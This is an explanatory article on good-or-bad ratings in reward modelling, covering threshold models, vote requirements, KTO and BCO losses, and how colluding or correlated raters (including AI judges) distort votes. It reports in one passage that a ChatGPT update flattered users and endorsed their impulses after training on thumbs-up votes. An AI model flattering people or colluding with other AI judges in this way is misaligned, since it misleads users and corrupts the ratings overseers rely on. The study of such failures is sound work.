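# Good-or-Bad Ratings in Reward Modelling and How They Withstand Collusion Among Raters

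## What a good-or-bad rating is and what counts as collusion

A reward model is a program that scores the quality of an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful answer or an engaging story, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. So developers collect judgements from raters, who may be people or other AI models, and fit the reward model to those judgements. Its scores then guide the training of the AI system.

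The simplest judgement a rater can give is a single vote, good or bad, on one output seen alone. Such votes are easy to collect, but they don't record the rater's reasons, so raters who vote good on one another's work regardless of its quality look at first like raters who agree.

### From judgements to a trained system

Learning a reward from human choices began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person chose between two short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to behave in ways the person would prefer while asking as few questions as possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

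First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than people scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to write higher-scoring answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

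The reward model scores outputs that no rater has seen, so whatever it learned from bad votes affects its scores for every similar output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models proxy objectives because training optimizes for the score, which only stands in for what people want.

AI models now do much of the rating. Good human data is expensive and hard to obtain, and Lambert notes that many teams new to the work use AI feedback instead. One common method is to give an AI judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge reads the prompt, the output and one criterion, then answers True or False. The reward is the criterion's weight if the answer is True and zero if it is False. The judge's answer sets the reward directly, with no separately trained model in between to smooth out a mistake. *Judging the Judges* (2026)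 held the rubric fixed and found that changing the judge made a meaningful difference to the trained system.

### Votes, scores and comparisons

A good-or-bad rating is a single vote on one output, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, or a label marking a solution to a maths problem correct or incorrect. A graded score also judges one output at a time but offers more than two options. For *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters give each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

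A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs, and developers train on this form most often. Raters can also say how much better the chosen output is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave raters six options, ranging from one response being "much better", through "slightly better", to the other being "much better". Developers do not always keep the degree. Lambert describes early work that collected choices on an eight-point scale but kept only which output was preferred before training. Ouyang and colleagues used every form in a single project, collecting rankings, an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no flags, including one for whether the answer made something up.

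A good-or-bad rating gives some information about an answer's absolute quality, which a comparison does not. The preferred answer in a comparison may only be the less wrong of two wrong ones, and the standard model of pairwise choice makes the same predictions if a constant is added to every score. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two methods. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes are enough to place an item roughly, but comparisons are more efficient for ordering items of nearly equal quality.

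"Binary feedback" can refer to two kinds of rating, and a result about one need not hold for the other. Many papers use the term for pairwise comparisons, because a comparison has two possible answers. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that binary feedback can beat richer feedback. Their theorem compares plain choices between two items with choices that also record the degree of preference, so it does not address thumbs-up votes. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), the term means a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output.

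### The table of votes

Good-or-bad ratings fit into a table where each row is a rater, each column is an output, and each cell is good, bad or empty. Each output also has a recorded author, the person or AI model that produced it. The good rate is the share of ratings that are good in a row, a column or the whole table.

Real tables of this kind are almost entirely empty. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 raters for HelpSteer2 and kept three annotations per response, which fills about 0.3% of the cells. Any two raters rarely judged the same outputs, so they often have few shared ratings to compare.

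The invented table below is much fuller. Six raters, A to F, have each produced one output and voted on the other five. The top row gives the correct vote, which the organiser of a real project would not have, and bold type marks the votes that depart from it. (Quality is really a matter of degree, with a line somewhere between good and bad.)

| | Output 1 (by A) | Output 2 (by B) | Output 3 (by C) | Output 4 (by D) | Output 5 (by E) | Output 6 (by F) |
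|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct vote* | bad | bad | good | good | bad | good |
| Rater A | – | **good** | good | **bad** | bad | good |
| Rater B | **good** | – | good | good | bad | good |
| Rater C | bad | bad | – | good | **good** | good |
| Rater D | bad | bad | good | – | **good** | good |
| Rater E | **good** | **good** | good | good | – | good |
| Rater F | bad | bad | **bad** | **bad** | bad | – |
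| *Good votes* | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The wrong votes have five different causes.

**Random noise.** Rater A skimmed output 4 and voted bad by mistake. Such mistakes are independent of one another, so they tend to cancel out as more raters vote. Some disagreement is normal even among screened and trained raters. Those used by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when choosing between answers, and their disagreements included honest differences of taste as well as mistakes.

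**Leniency.** E honestly votes good on everything because E has a low bar, so we learn little from a good vote by E but would learn a lot from a bad one. Goldberger and Rudi point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas a comparison is unambiguous, since even E would have to pick one of the two. But similar habits can return when raters also say how much better one option is. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from another mostly hedged. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but easier prompts could also explain it. Educational testers have long measured how severe each examiner is, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) and *Rating the Raters* (2026) apply their methods to AI evaluation.

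**Shared error.** C and D are two AI raters running on the same underlying model. Output 5 is fluent but wrong, and both rate it good without knowing how the other voted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or on the same base architecture, and also for models that are individually accurate. Using raters with different designs may not help, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they agreed with each other more than with the correct labels.

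Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges and concluded that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of correlated votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It gives the same result, 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. If ρ stays at 0.21, adding more judges can never raise the effective number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

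People also share errors, and a common preference for agreement can skew their ratings without any coordination. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such votes sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

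F, the one dishonest rater, knows that outputs 3 and 4 are good but votes them bad so that F's own output 6 stands out. As a result, output 6 is the only one with five good votes. If F had voted honestly, output 3 would have had five too. F's votes are also the exact opposite of E's. From the votes alone, F could just as well be an honest rater with a very high standard.

Raters collude when they coordinate their votes, so that the votes stop reflecting their own assessment. In one form of collusion, called mutual inflation, raters vote good on one another's work whatever its quality. For example, A and B might each vote good on the other's bad output. Two raters are the smallest possible colluding group. A larger group in which every member supports every other is called a clique.

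Counting matching votes would not expose A and B. They agreed on three of the four outputs they both judged, while C and D, who never coordinated, agreed on all four of theirs. A and B stand out only when we check who wrote each output, because each is generous where the other stands to gain. Even that is weak evidence in such a small table, since E was just as generous to both of them out of leniency.

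Raters can collude without communicating or making an agreement. For example, B might vote good on A's work, A might notice and return the favour, and both might carry on because they benefit. Their votes then depend on each other instead of on the outputs. A useful test is whether A would go back to voting bad on B's bad work if B's favours stopped. If so, the two were colluding, and if not, A's good votes have some other cause.

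The test also distinguishes collusion from shared error that resembles it. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. Two copies of such a model would give each other good votes. But each would vote the same way even if the other always voted bad, so this is shared error, not collusion. The distinction matters in practice because using a different judge may remove this kind of bias, while stopping collusion requires removing either the raters' means of coordinating or their reason to do so.

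### When raters have a stake in the result

A rater with nothing to gain can be careless, lenient or mistaken, but has little reason to coordinate with anyone. When raters do have a reason to coordinate, it usually comes from one of three arrangements.

Raters may produce outputs as well as judge them, as in the table above. Academic peer review works this way, and so do groups of AI agents that check one another's work. Ordinary reward-model data can come close to this arrangement. In HelpSteer2, human annotators from the data company Scale AI wrote 5.9% of the responses, and Scale AI also supplied the raters. A conventional project keeps the overlap small by having AI models write nearly all the responses.

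Raters may also gain by agreeing with each other. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five annotations per response and kept the three that agreed most, and the vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Together with clearer guidelines, these measures raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples where raters still differed by more than two points then raised it to 0.791. Filtering by agreement is meant to catch careless raters, who disagree with everybody. But even without a bonus for agreement, it gives raters who want to keep the job some reason to guess the majority's vote, and a colluding group would pass the filter more easily than one honest rater who disagrees.

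Finally, raters may care how the trained system behaves. A company's staff could give a good rating to every answer that recommends its product, or campaigners to every answer that supports their views. They need not have written any of the outputs, so the record of authors, which exposed A and B, would not help identify them.

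## How much quality a good-or-bad rating can express

Even when every rater is honest and careful, two answers can both be rated good and still differ greatly in quality. A reward model needs information about that difference, and combining many votes can recover much of it. The number of votes required depends on where the raters draw the line between good and bad and, less obviously, on how inconsistent they are.

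### The threshold model

The threshold model gives each output a latent quality q, a number that nobody observes directly. Each rater has a threshold t, the quality at which that rater is equally likely to say good or bad. The probability of a good vote is

P(good) = σ(q − t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Each extra unit of quality multiplies the odds of a good vote by e, or about 2.7. A lenient rater has a low t. Educational testers use the same formula for exams, with a student's ability in place of q and a question's difficulty in place of t.

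The predictions depend only on the difference q − t. Adding 1 to every quality and every threshold changes none of them, so the votes can be used to measure only how good an output is relative to the raters' standards.

Averaging many good-or-bad votes can recover a degree of quality that no single vote expresses. If two outputs have quality 0.5 and 2.0 and all raters have t = 0, about 62 out of 100 raters will vote good on the weaker output and about 88 on the stronger one. Inverting the formula gives q = t + ln(p / (1 − p)), which converts the share of good votes, p, back into 0.5 and 2.0.

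This works only because the raters are noisy. A rater with no noise votes good whenever q is above t, so both outputs would get 100 good votes out of 100. Those votes would show that both outputs are above t, but not by how much, and another thousand votes would add nothing. Asking an AI judge again also adds nothing if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Differences in raters' thresholds can make an output's good rate rise with its quality, just as noise can. If raters are perfectly consistent but draw the line in different places, the good rate is the share of raters whose threshold lies below the output's quality. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models raters who agree on the true order of the items and never make mistakes, but who each have a private threshold. The first rater splits the items into a good pile and a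 bad pile. Each later rater can split at most one of the existing piles, and two items stay tied until some rater's threshold lands between them. Very close pairs occur often enough that the expected number of raters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, no matter how few items there are.

Good-or-bad ratings can produce an almost complete ranking, but this takes many raters. Villemaud and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by adding up how many places the items could still move. With n items and m raters, and thresholds distributed like the items' scores, this total is about 2n²/m once m is much larger than n. For 100 items, 10,000 raters bring the total down to 2, which corresponds to one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. Sorting the same items takes around 660 error-free comparisons. The organiser can't pick out the useful raters in advance, because the only way to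 learn a rater's threshold is to ask that rater questions.

A scale with k grades gives each rater k − 1 thresholds and cuts the number of raters by that factor, so a five-point scale would need a quarter as many. The thresholds also have to lie where the items are. Suppose that all the outputs sit in the top fifth of the range while the thresholds spread evenly over the whole of it. Four raters in five then contribute nothing, and the organiser needs five times as many. (Noise helps only when thresholds are too alike. In this setting, where they vary already, Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make ranking harder.)

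### How many votes it takes

If the outputs of quality 0.5 and 2.0 each get one vote from the noisy raters with t = 0, both votes are good with probability 0.62 × 0.88, or 55%, and both are bad with probability 0.38 × 0.12, or a little under 5%. So the outputs tie about 59% of the time. The better one wins 33% of the time and the worse one 7%.

When the two votes differ, they favour the better output 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choice, predicts the same rate for a direct comparison of the two outputs (σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82). If the same rater casts both votes, the threshold cancels out of this figure, and the rater's leniency affects only how often the votes tie. Two good-or-bad votes from one rater are therefore equivalent to a comparison that, for these outputs, ends in a tie more than half the time.

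To separate two outputs reliably, the gap between their good rates has to stand out from the noise. A common yardstick is a gap of two standard errors, at which the better output comes out ahead about 98% of the time. If the outputs' true good rates are p₁ and p₂, the votes needed on each are

n = 4 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For qualities 0 and 1, the good rates are 0.50 and 0.73, which gives n = 4 × 0.447 / 0.0534, or 34 votes per output. The table shows the same calculation for higher qualities.

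| Qualities of the two outputs | Expected good rates | Votes needed on each output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 34 |
| 1 and 2 | 73% and 88% | 54 |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 117 |
| 3 and 4 | 95% and 98.2% | about 290 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | about 760 |

The outputs in each row are one unit apart, but separating 4 from 5 takes more than twenty times as many votes as separating 0 from 1. After 760 votes each, the only difference between the outputs of quality 4 and 5 is that the first has about 14 bad votes and the second has about 5.

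A good-or-bad scale is therefore worst at distinguishing outputs when nearly all of them are good. This is a problem for reward modelling because successful training makes such outputs more common. The problem appears earlier with lenient raters. A rater with t = −4 judges outputs of quality 0 and 1 as other raters judge outputs of quality 4 and 5.

Direct comparisons avoid the problem because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two qualities. By the same standard, 15 comparisons are enough to separate 4 from 5, or 0 from 1. Each comparison requires reading two outputs, so separating 4 from 5 takes 30 readings, compared with more than 1,500 using good-or-bad ratings.

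The organiser can also move the threshold by changing the question. Asking whether an answer is excellent, instead of whether it is good, might raise t to 4.5. Separating 4 from 5 then takes 32 votes on each output, but separating 0 from 1 takes about 470 because outputs that weak hardly ever get a good vote. A strict question therefore suits a project whose outputs are already strong.

These counts assume independent votes, and real projects rarely collect nearly that many. HelpSteer2, for example, kept three annotations per response. Adding AI judges may not help much, because judges with errors as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured could not supply the equivalent of even the 34 independent votes in the first row. In practice, no output gets enough votes to establish its quality from those votes alone, so the reward model has to pool votes on similar outputs.

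### Whether recording the strength of a preference helps

If one vote carries so little, asking raters for more detail seems the obvious cure. Xu and colleagues argue that for comparisons the extra detail can do harm. In their model a rater compares two items and answers with a whole number k between −K and K, leaving out zero. The sign says which item is better and the size says how strongly the rater prefers it. With K = 2 the answers might run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" without a neutral option. The probability of answer k is proportional to

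exp[φ(sign(k) · γ) + ψ(k)],

where γ is the true gap in quality. The function φ turns the gap into a tendency to choose one item over the other, and ψ sets how often raters use each strength.

The counting algorithm ranks items by adding up their scores from each comparison. An item gains 3 when a rater prefers it by three grades and loses 3 when a rater prefers its rival by three grades. Binarising the data replaces every 3 with a 1 before adding up. Both versions approach the true ranking as comparisons accumulate, but Xu and colleagues prove that the binarised version converges faster, and that its expected error becomes negligible relative to that of the graded version.

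The graded tally needs more comparisons because the strengths vary. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared average strength divided by the variance of the strengths. The formulas for two items imply that the graded tally needs 1 + cosh²(φ(γ)) / SNR times as many comparisons to be equally reliable, which is close to 1 + 1/SNR when the items are nearly equal. One of the simulations used four strengths with an SNR of 4.55, so the graded tally needed about 22% more comparisons. If raters use only the mildest and the strongest of eight grades, the SNR can fall to 0.65, and the graded tally then needs two and a half times as many comparisons.

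In simulations with 10 or 20 items and five strengths, the binarised tally had the lower average error in every setting. With only two items, it had the lower error once there were enough comparisons, and fewer were needed when the gap between the items was wide. The simulated data came from the model itself, so the results confirm the algebra but can't show that real raters behave like the model.

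The benefit depends heavily on the model's assumption that the true gap affects which item wins but not how strongly raters prefer it. A rater facing an enormous gap is as likely to answer "slightly better" as a rater facing a tiny one, provided both pick the same item. The strengths therefore contain no information about quality, and including them in the tally can only add noise.

The strengths that raters give for their preferences do contain some information about how much better one response is than another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters score two responses to the same prompt from 0 to 4 and then say which was better and by how much. The helpfulness scores differed by one point in 58% of the slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93% of the strong ones. The same people gave both answers in one task, which probably made the two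 more consistent. But a reward model trained with more weight on strong preferences also scored higher on a standard benchmark than one trained without regard to strength, at 92.7 against 91.5. Another way of using the strengths in training brought no gain, so the benefit depends on how they are used.

Xu and colleagues also tested their result on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. They kept films with at least 200 ratings, took the difference between each user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, and dropped ties. For each pair of films, they learned a preference from 70% of the comparisons and predicted the rest. Counting how many users preferred each film predicted the held-out choices more accurately than adding up the rating differences, and the advantage was far too consistent to be chance. But the test favoured counting because it scored only the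 direction of each choice, and the majority's direction is the natural guess. A test that scored how much better one film was might have favoured adding up the differences.

For good-or-bad ratings, the theorem's most important limit is that it excludes ties. In the example above, two outputs with one vote each tied 59% of the time, so the theorem leaves out the main drawback of the good-or-bad scale. It also assumes honest, independent raters, so it does not account for the larger votes a colluder could cast on a finer scale.

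### Using ratings and comparisons together

The HelpSteer2-Preference data allow a fairer test of ratings against comparisons than most, because the same raters gave both for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and scored them on RewardBench, where the reward model must pick the better of two responses in each of 2,985 tasks. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained on preferences alone scored 92.7. The sampling error with this many tasks is around half a point, so the two scores are effectively equal.

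Training first on ratings and then on preferences gave a score of 93.7, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised it to 94.1. The gain from using both kinds of data is small, but it seems to come from differences that the five-point scale did not capture. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one response. A good-or-bad scale would give many more pairs equal ratings, so it should miss more of these differences, although the study did not include one.

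Ratings still have an advantage over preferences, because a model trained on them gives scores that mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. These scores usually stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best preference-trained model gave scores between about −33 and 3, which can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

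*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model that learns from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison between the output and an imaginary item whose quality is the threshold, which it estimates along with everything else. For good-or-bad votes, this amounts to the threshold model with one t for all raters. It also gives another way to see why votes fail to distinguish the best outputs from one another, since every vote compares an output with the same middling item and the best outputs all beat it easily.

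In their first simulations, Fageot and colleagues used 100 items, answers on a continuous scale, and ratings and comparisons that cost the same. It hardly mattered whether they spent the budget on ratings, comparisons or both. They then looked for a setting in which a mixture would do better, and found one where mistakes about the best items count most, a few items are far better than the rest, and the organiser collects ratings first to focus the comparisons on highly rated items. In this setting, a mixture beat either method alone, even when a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating and both allowed only two answers.

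The largest gain came when the model was also given each item's membership in one of five groups. A correlation with true quality, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 for either method alone to over 0.9 for a mixture. The exact split made little difference as long as each method got at least a tenth of the budget. The whole budget was enough for 1,000 good-or-bad votes per item, yet votes alone reached only 0.6, which fits the large requirements in the table above. Simulations with continuous answers reached similar accuracy on budgets of 500 to 1,500 units, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 for two-way answers, but each comparison also used fewer units in those runs.

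All of these results come from synthetic data, and the researchers deliberately searched for the favourable setting. That setting does resemble reward modelling in one respect, because training rewards the outputs that score highest and mistakes among those outputs do the most damage. Comparisons may also take less effort in practice, since most of a rater's effort goes into reading a long answer, and comparing it with one they have already read adds little.

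### Several yes-or-no questions about one output

Developers can measure degrees of quality with yes-or-no votes by asking several questions about each output. For a summary, they might ask whether it is readable, whether it is accurate, whether it covers every main point, and whether an expert would publish it unchanged. The number of yeses then ranges from 0 to 4.

Asking four questions helps because their thresholds differ. If they all had the same threshold, they would only be repeated votes on the same thing. If the thresholds are 0, 2, 4 and 6, then by the same standard as before, separating outputs of quality 4 and 5 takes 18 rounds of the four questions, or 72 answers per output instead of about 760. Separating 0 and 1 takes 20 rounds, or 80 answers instead of 34. The list therefore needs more than twice as many answers for ordinary outputs, but only about a tenth as many for excellent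 ones.

This arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent once the output's quality is known. They often won't be, because a rater who likes an output may say yes to every question. Real criteria also measure different things. An inaccurate but readable summary and an accurate but unreadable one can get the same total, so someone must decide how much each question counts, as the weighted rubrics used with AI judges require.

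Checklists can make AI judges agree more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, first had judges score answers freely along a few abstract dimensions. The developers then wrote a checklist for each question, froze it, and had the judges mark every item as met, partly met or not met. The rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* attributes the increase to the frozen checklist, because every judge then evaluates the same criteria. If so, the gain came from specifying the criteria, and the coarser marks may have contributed little. Human experts had not yet checked the verdicts, so some of the agreement may be shared error.

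*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve AI judges' evaluations. Even the items that made evaluations worse often overlapped with items that people had written, so a sensible-looking criterion can still be a bad one. The study used one English dataset for comparisons and one for direct scoring.

### Yes-or-no and graded verdicts from AI judges

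The number of grades an AI judge can use reliably can differ from the number a scale offers. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the threshold model to seven AI judges, with one threshold for each step up a graded scale and a single threshold for yes-or-no answers. They gave each judge the same question in four nearly identical wordings and estimated what share of the variation in its verdicts reflected real differences between the outputs. By convention, a share of 0.7 is acceptable.

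Judges rated a set of chatbot replies on five questions, answering two with yes or no and three on a three-point scale. For the yes-or-no questions, reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53 on whether a reply was understandable, but 0.70 to 0.73 on whether it was grounded in the facts supplied. For the three-point questions, it was between 0.70 and 0.87 in 20 of 21 cases. Two grades can evidently be enough for one question and too few for another. Reliability may have been low for understandability because nearly every reply was understandable, so almost all votes would have been good. More detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning raised reliability on this question for every judge, but never to 0.7.

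Choi and colleagues then reran the three-point questions with more grades. Using five points raised reliability to between 0.90 and 0.95, while using seven did not consistently raise it further and sometimes lowered it. They did not rerun the yes-or-no questions on a graded scale, so the benefit of moving from two grades to five remains a guess. Reliability here means consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake under all four wordings scores well.

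Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the rating scale affects agreement between AI judges and people. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The AI panel's average scores agreed with the students' at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best on one benchmark of open-ended questions.

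The experiment varied the numbers at the ends of the scale, not how finely raters could score. All the raters could use fractions, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the result doesn't support coarse scales. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters of written text were more consistent on fine-grained scales than on coarse or two-way ones. A direct test for AI judges would put the same question to the same judge twice, once as yes or no and once with five grades, and compare both sets of verdicts with people's.

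## Training a reward model on good-or-bad labels

The usual way to pool votes on many outputs is logistic regression, with a language model processing the text. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the votes. Either way, the votes can mislead the training even when every rater is honest.

### Fitting and using the scores

The organiser starts with a list of votes, each recorded with a prompt x, an output y, the vote v (1 for good, 0 for bad) and, ideally, the rater's identity. The reward model assigns the prompt and output a score r(x, y). The threshold model converts this score into a predicted probability of a good vote, σ(r), with the raters' threshold fixed at zero.

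Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over all votes:

L = −[v ln σ(r) + (1 − v) ln(1 − σ(r))].

If the reward model gives an output a score of 2, it predicts an 88% chance of a good vote. A good vote then adds 0.13 to the loss, while a bad vote adds 2.13. The slope of the loss is σ(r) − v, where r is the score and v is 1 for a good vote and 0 for a bad one, so a good vote pushes the score up with a force of 0.12 and a bad vote pushes it down with a force of 0.88. If 88 out of 100 votes on outputs of this kind are good, the pushes balance and the score stays at 2.

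The next step is to check calibration, or whether the predicted chances match the votes. The organiser sets some prompts aside before training and later groups their outputs by predicted chance. Where the model predicts about 75%, about 75% of the votes should be good. If only 65% are, the scores may be too extreme, and dividing them all by a constant often helps. Calibration doesn't measure quality, so if raters reward flattery, a well-calibrated model gives flattering answers high scores.

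Finally, training on the scores adjusts the AI system to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the system writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before this training began. The second term penalises the system for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal result has a simple form:

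π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the system was originally equally likely to write either of two answers, which score 2 and 1. With β = 0.5, the ideal system writes the first answer 7.4 times as often as the second. With β = 0.1, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often, so an error of one unit in the scores can determine which answer users see. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how often the ideal system writes each one, because that depends only on the differences between their scores.

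### Training directly on the votes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, runs this formula backwards. Instead of learning a score and then finding the system that maximises it, DPO treats the system's own change in probability as the score:

r_θ(x, y) = β ln[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here θ stands for the system's adjustable weights. A positive score means the system has become more likely to write the answer than it was at the start. DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

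Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replaced the pairs with separate good and bad labels. Their method, BCO, applies the logistic loss to r_θ:

L = −mean over good outputs of ln σ(r_θ − δ) − mean over bad outputs of w(x) ln σ(−(r_θ − δ)).

The weight w(x) corrects for hard prompts, as explained below. The reference point δ is the midpoint between the average score of the good outputs and the average score of the bad ones. It serves the same purpose as the raters' threshold in the threshold model. Good outputs should score above δ and bad outputs below it.

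Jung and colleagues chose the midpoint because it brings the loss closer to DPO's. They prove that, for a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, the logistic loss is always larger than DPO's loss, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss. The size of the gap depends on δ. If the good answer scores 3 and the bad one scores 1, DPO's loss is 0.13. The logistic loss is 1.36 with δ = 0, mostly because the bad answer still has a positive score, and 0.63 with δ at the midpoint, 2.

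BCO's predecessor is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on the psychology of gambling. Kahneman and Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point. In KTO, the loss on a good output is

λ_D [1 − σ(r_θ − z)],

and the loss on a bad output is λ_U [1 − σ(z − r_θ)]. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable outputs count. The reference point z is β times an estimate of how far the whole system has drifted from its starting point. To get this estimate cheaply, KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of new to old probability, and replaces a negative average with zero.

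KTO's loss on a single vote can't exceed λ_D or λ_U, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit. Suppose a good vote lands on an output that scores 4 below the reference point. Both losses push the score up, but the logistic loss has a gradient of size 0.98, while KTO's, with λ_D = 1, is only 0.02. KTO therefore almost ignores votes that strongly contradict what the system has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled examples, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The protection should be weaker against a mistake that many raters share, since the system may learn the mistake early, after which those votes no longer contradict it.

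Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on a set of school maths problems from 40.0 to 53.5. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers still beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on pairs, although the margins of error overlap. Jung and colleagues, however, found that on one of their two comparison datasets, KTO's improvement was only about half of DPO's, while the logistic loss with δ performed about as well as DPO.

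None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes from real users. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the preferred answer in each comparison good and the other bad, even though both might have been good. Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on graded data, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as good and anything lower as bad. The results show that models trained with these losses can learn from good-or-bad labels, but not how well the losses handle real users' voting habits. KTO is still in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, adapts it to code-writing models.

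### Correcting for bad labels that are wrong

Good-or-bad labels can also come from data that nobody rated. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, from May 2026, trains a model to write like a particular user by labelling that user's past texts good and other users' texts bad. However, many of the "bad" texts are competent, and the user could have written some of them, so penalising them all teaches the model to avoid ordinary good writing.

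The paper's correction assumes that a share α of the other users' texts resemble the target user's own. The loss from calling the whole set bad is then a mixture of two losses, one from texts the user might have written and one from texts that really differ. The user's own texts provide an estimate of the first, so subtracting it leaves the second:

L = L_good(user) + [1 / (1 − α)] · max{0, L_bad(others) − α · L_bad(user)}.

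L_good and L_bad are the average losses from labelling a set of texts good or bad. For example, if α = 0.3, L_bad(others) = 0.9 and L_bad(user) = 1.5, the corrected loss on the bad texts is (0.9 − 0.45) / 0.7, or about 0.64. The formula takes the maximum with zero because a flexible model could otherwise drive the difference below zero by overfitting.

To estimate α, the researchers train a classifier to tell the user's texts from everyone else's. They then divide its average output on other users' texts by its average output on texts by the user that they left out of training. If these averages are 0.24 and 0.80, α is 0.3.

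The experiments covered five writing tasks, including news headlines, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The score measured the overlap between the words the model wrote and the words the user had written. On reviews, ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts scored 0.319. KTO and BCO, using the uncorrected bad labels, scored 0.298 and 0.315, and the corrected method scored 0.353. On all five tasks, using uncorrected bad labels was worse than using no bad labels, and the corrected method scored highest. It also beat a method that built pairs for DPO, which scored 0.335 on reviews.

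As expected, the correction also worked best with a larger α when the researchers chose other users similar to the target, and with a smaller α when they chose dissimilar ones. But word overlap is a crude measure of personal style, and the results are sensitive to α. The method also needs other people's raw texts, which may be private.

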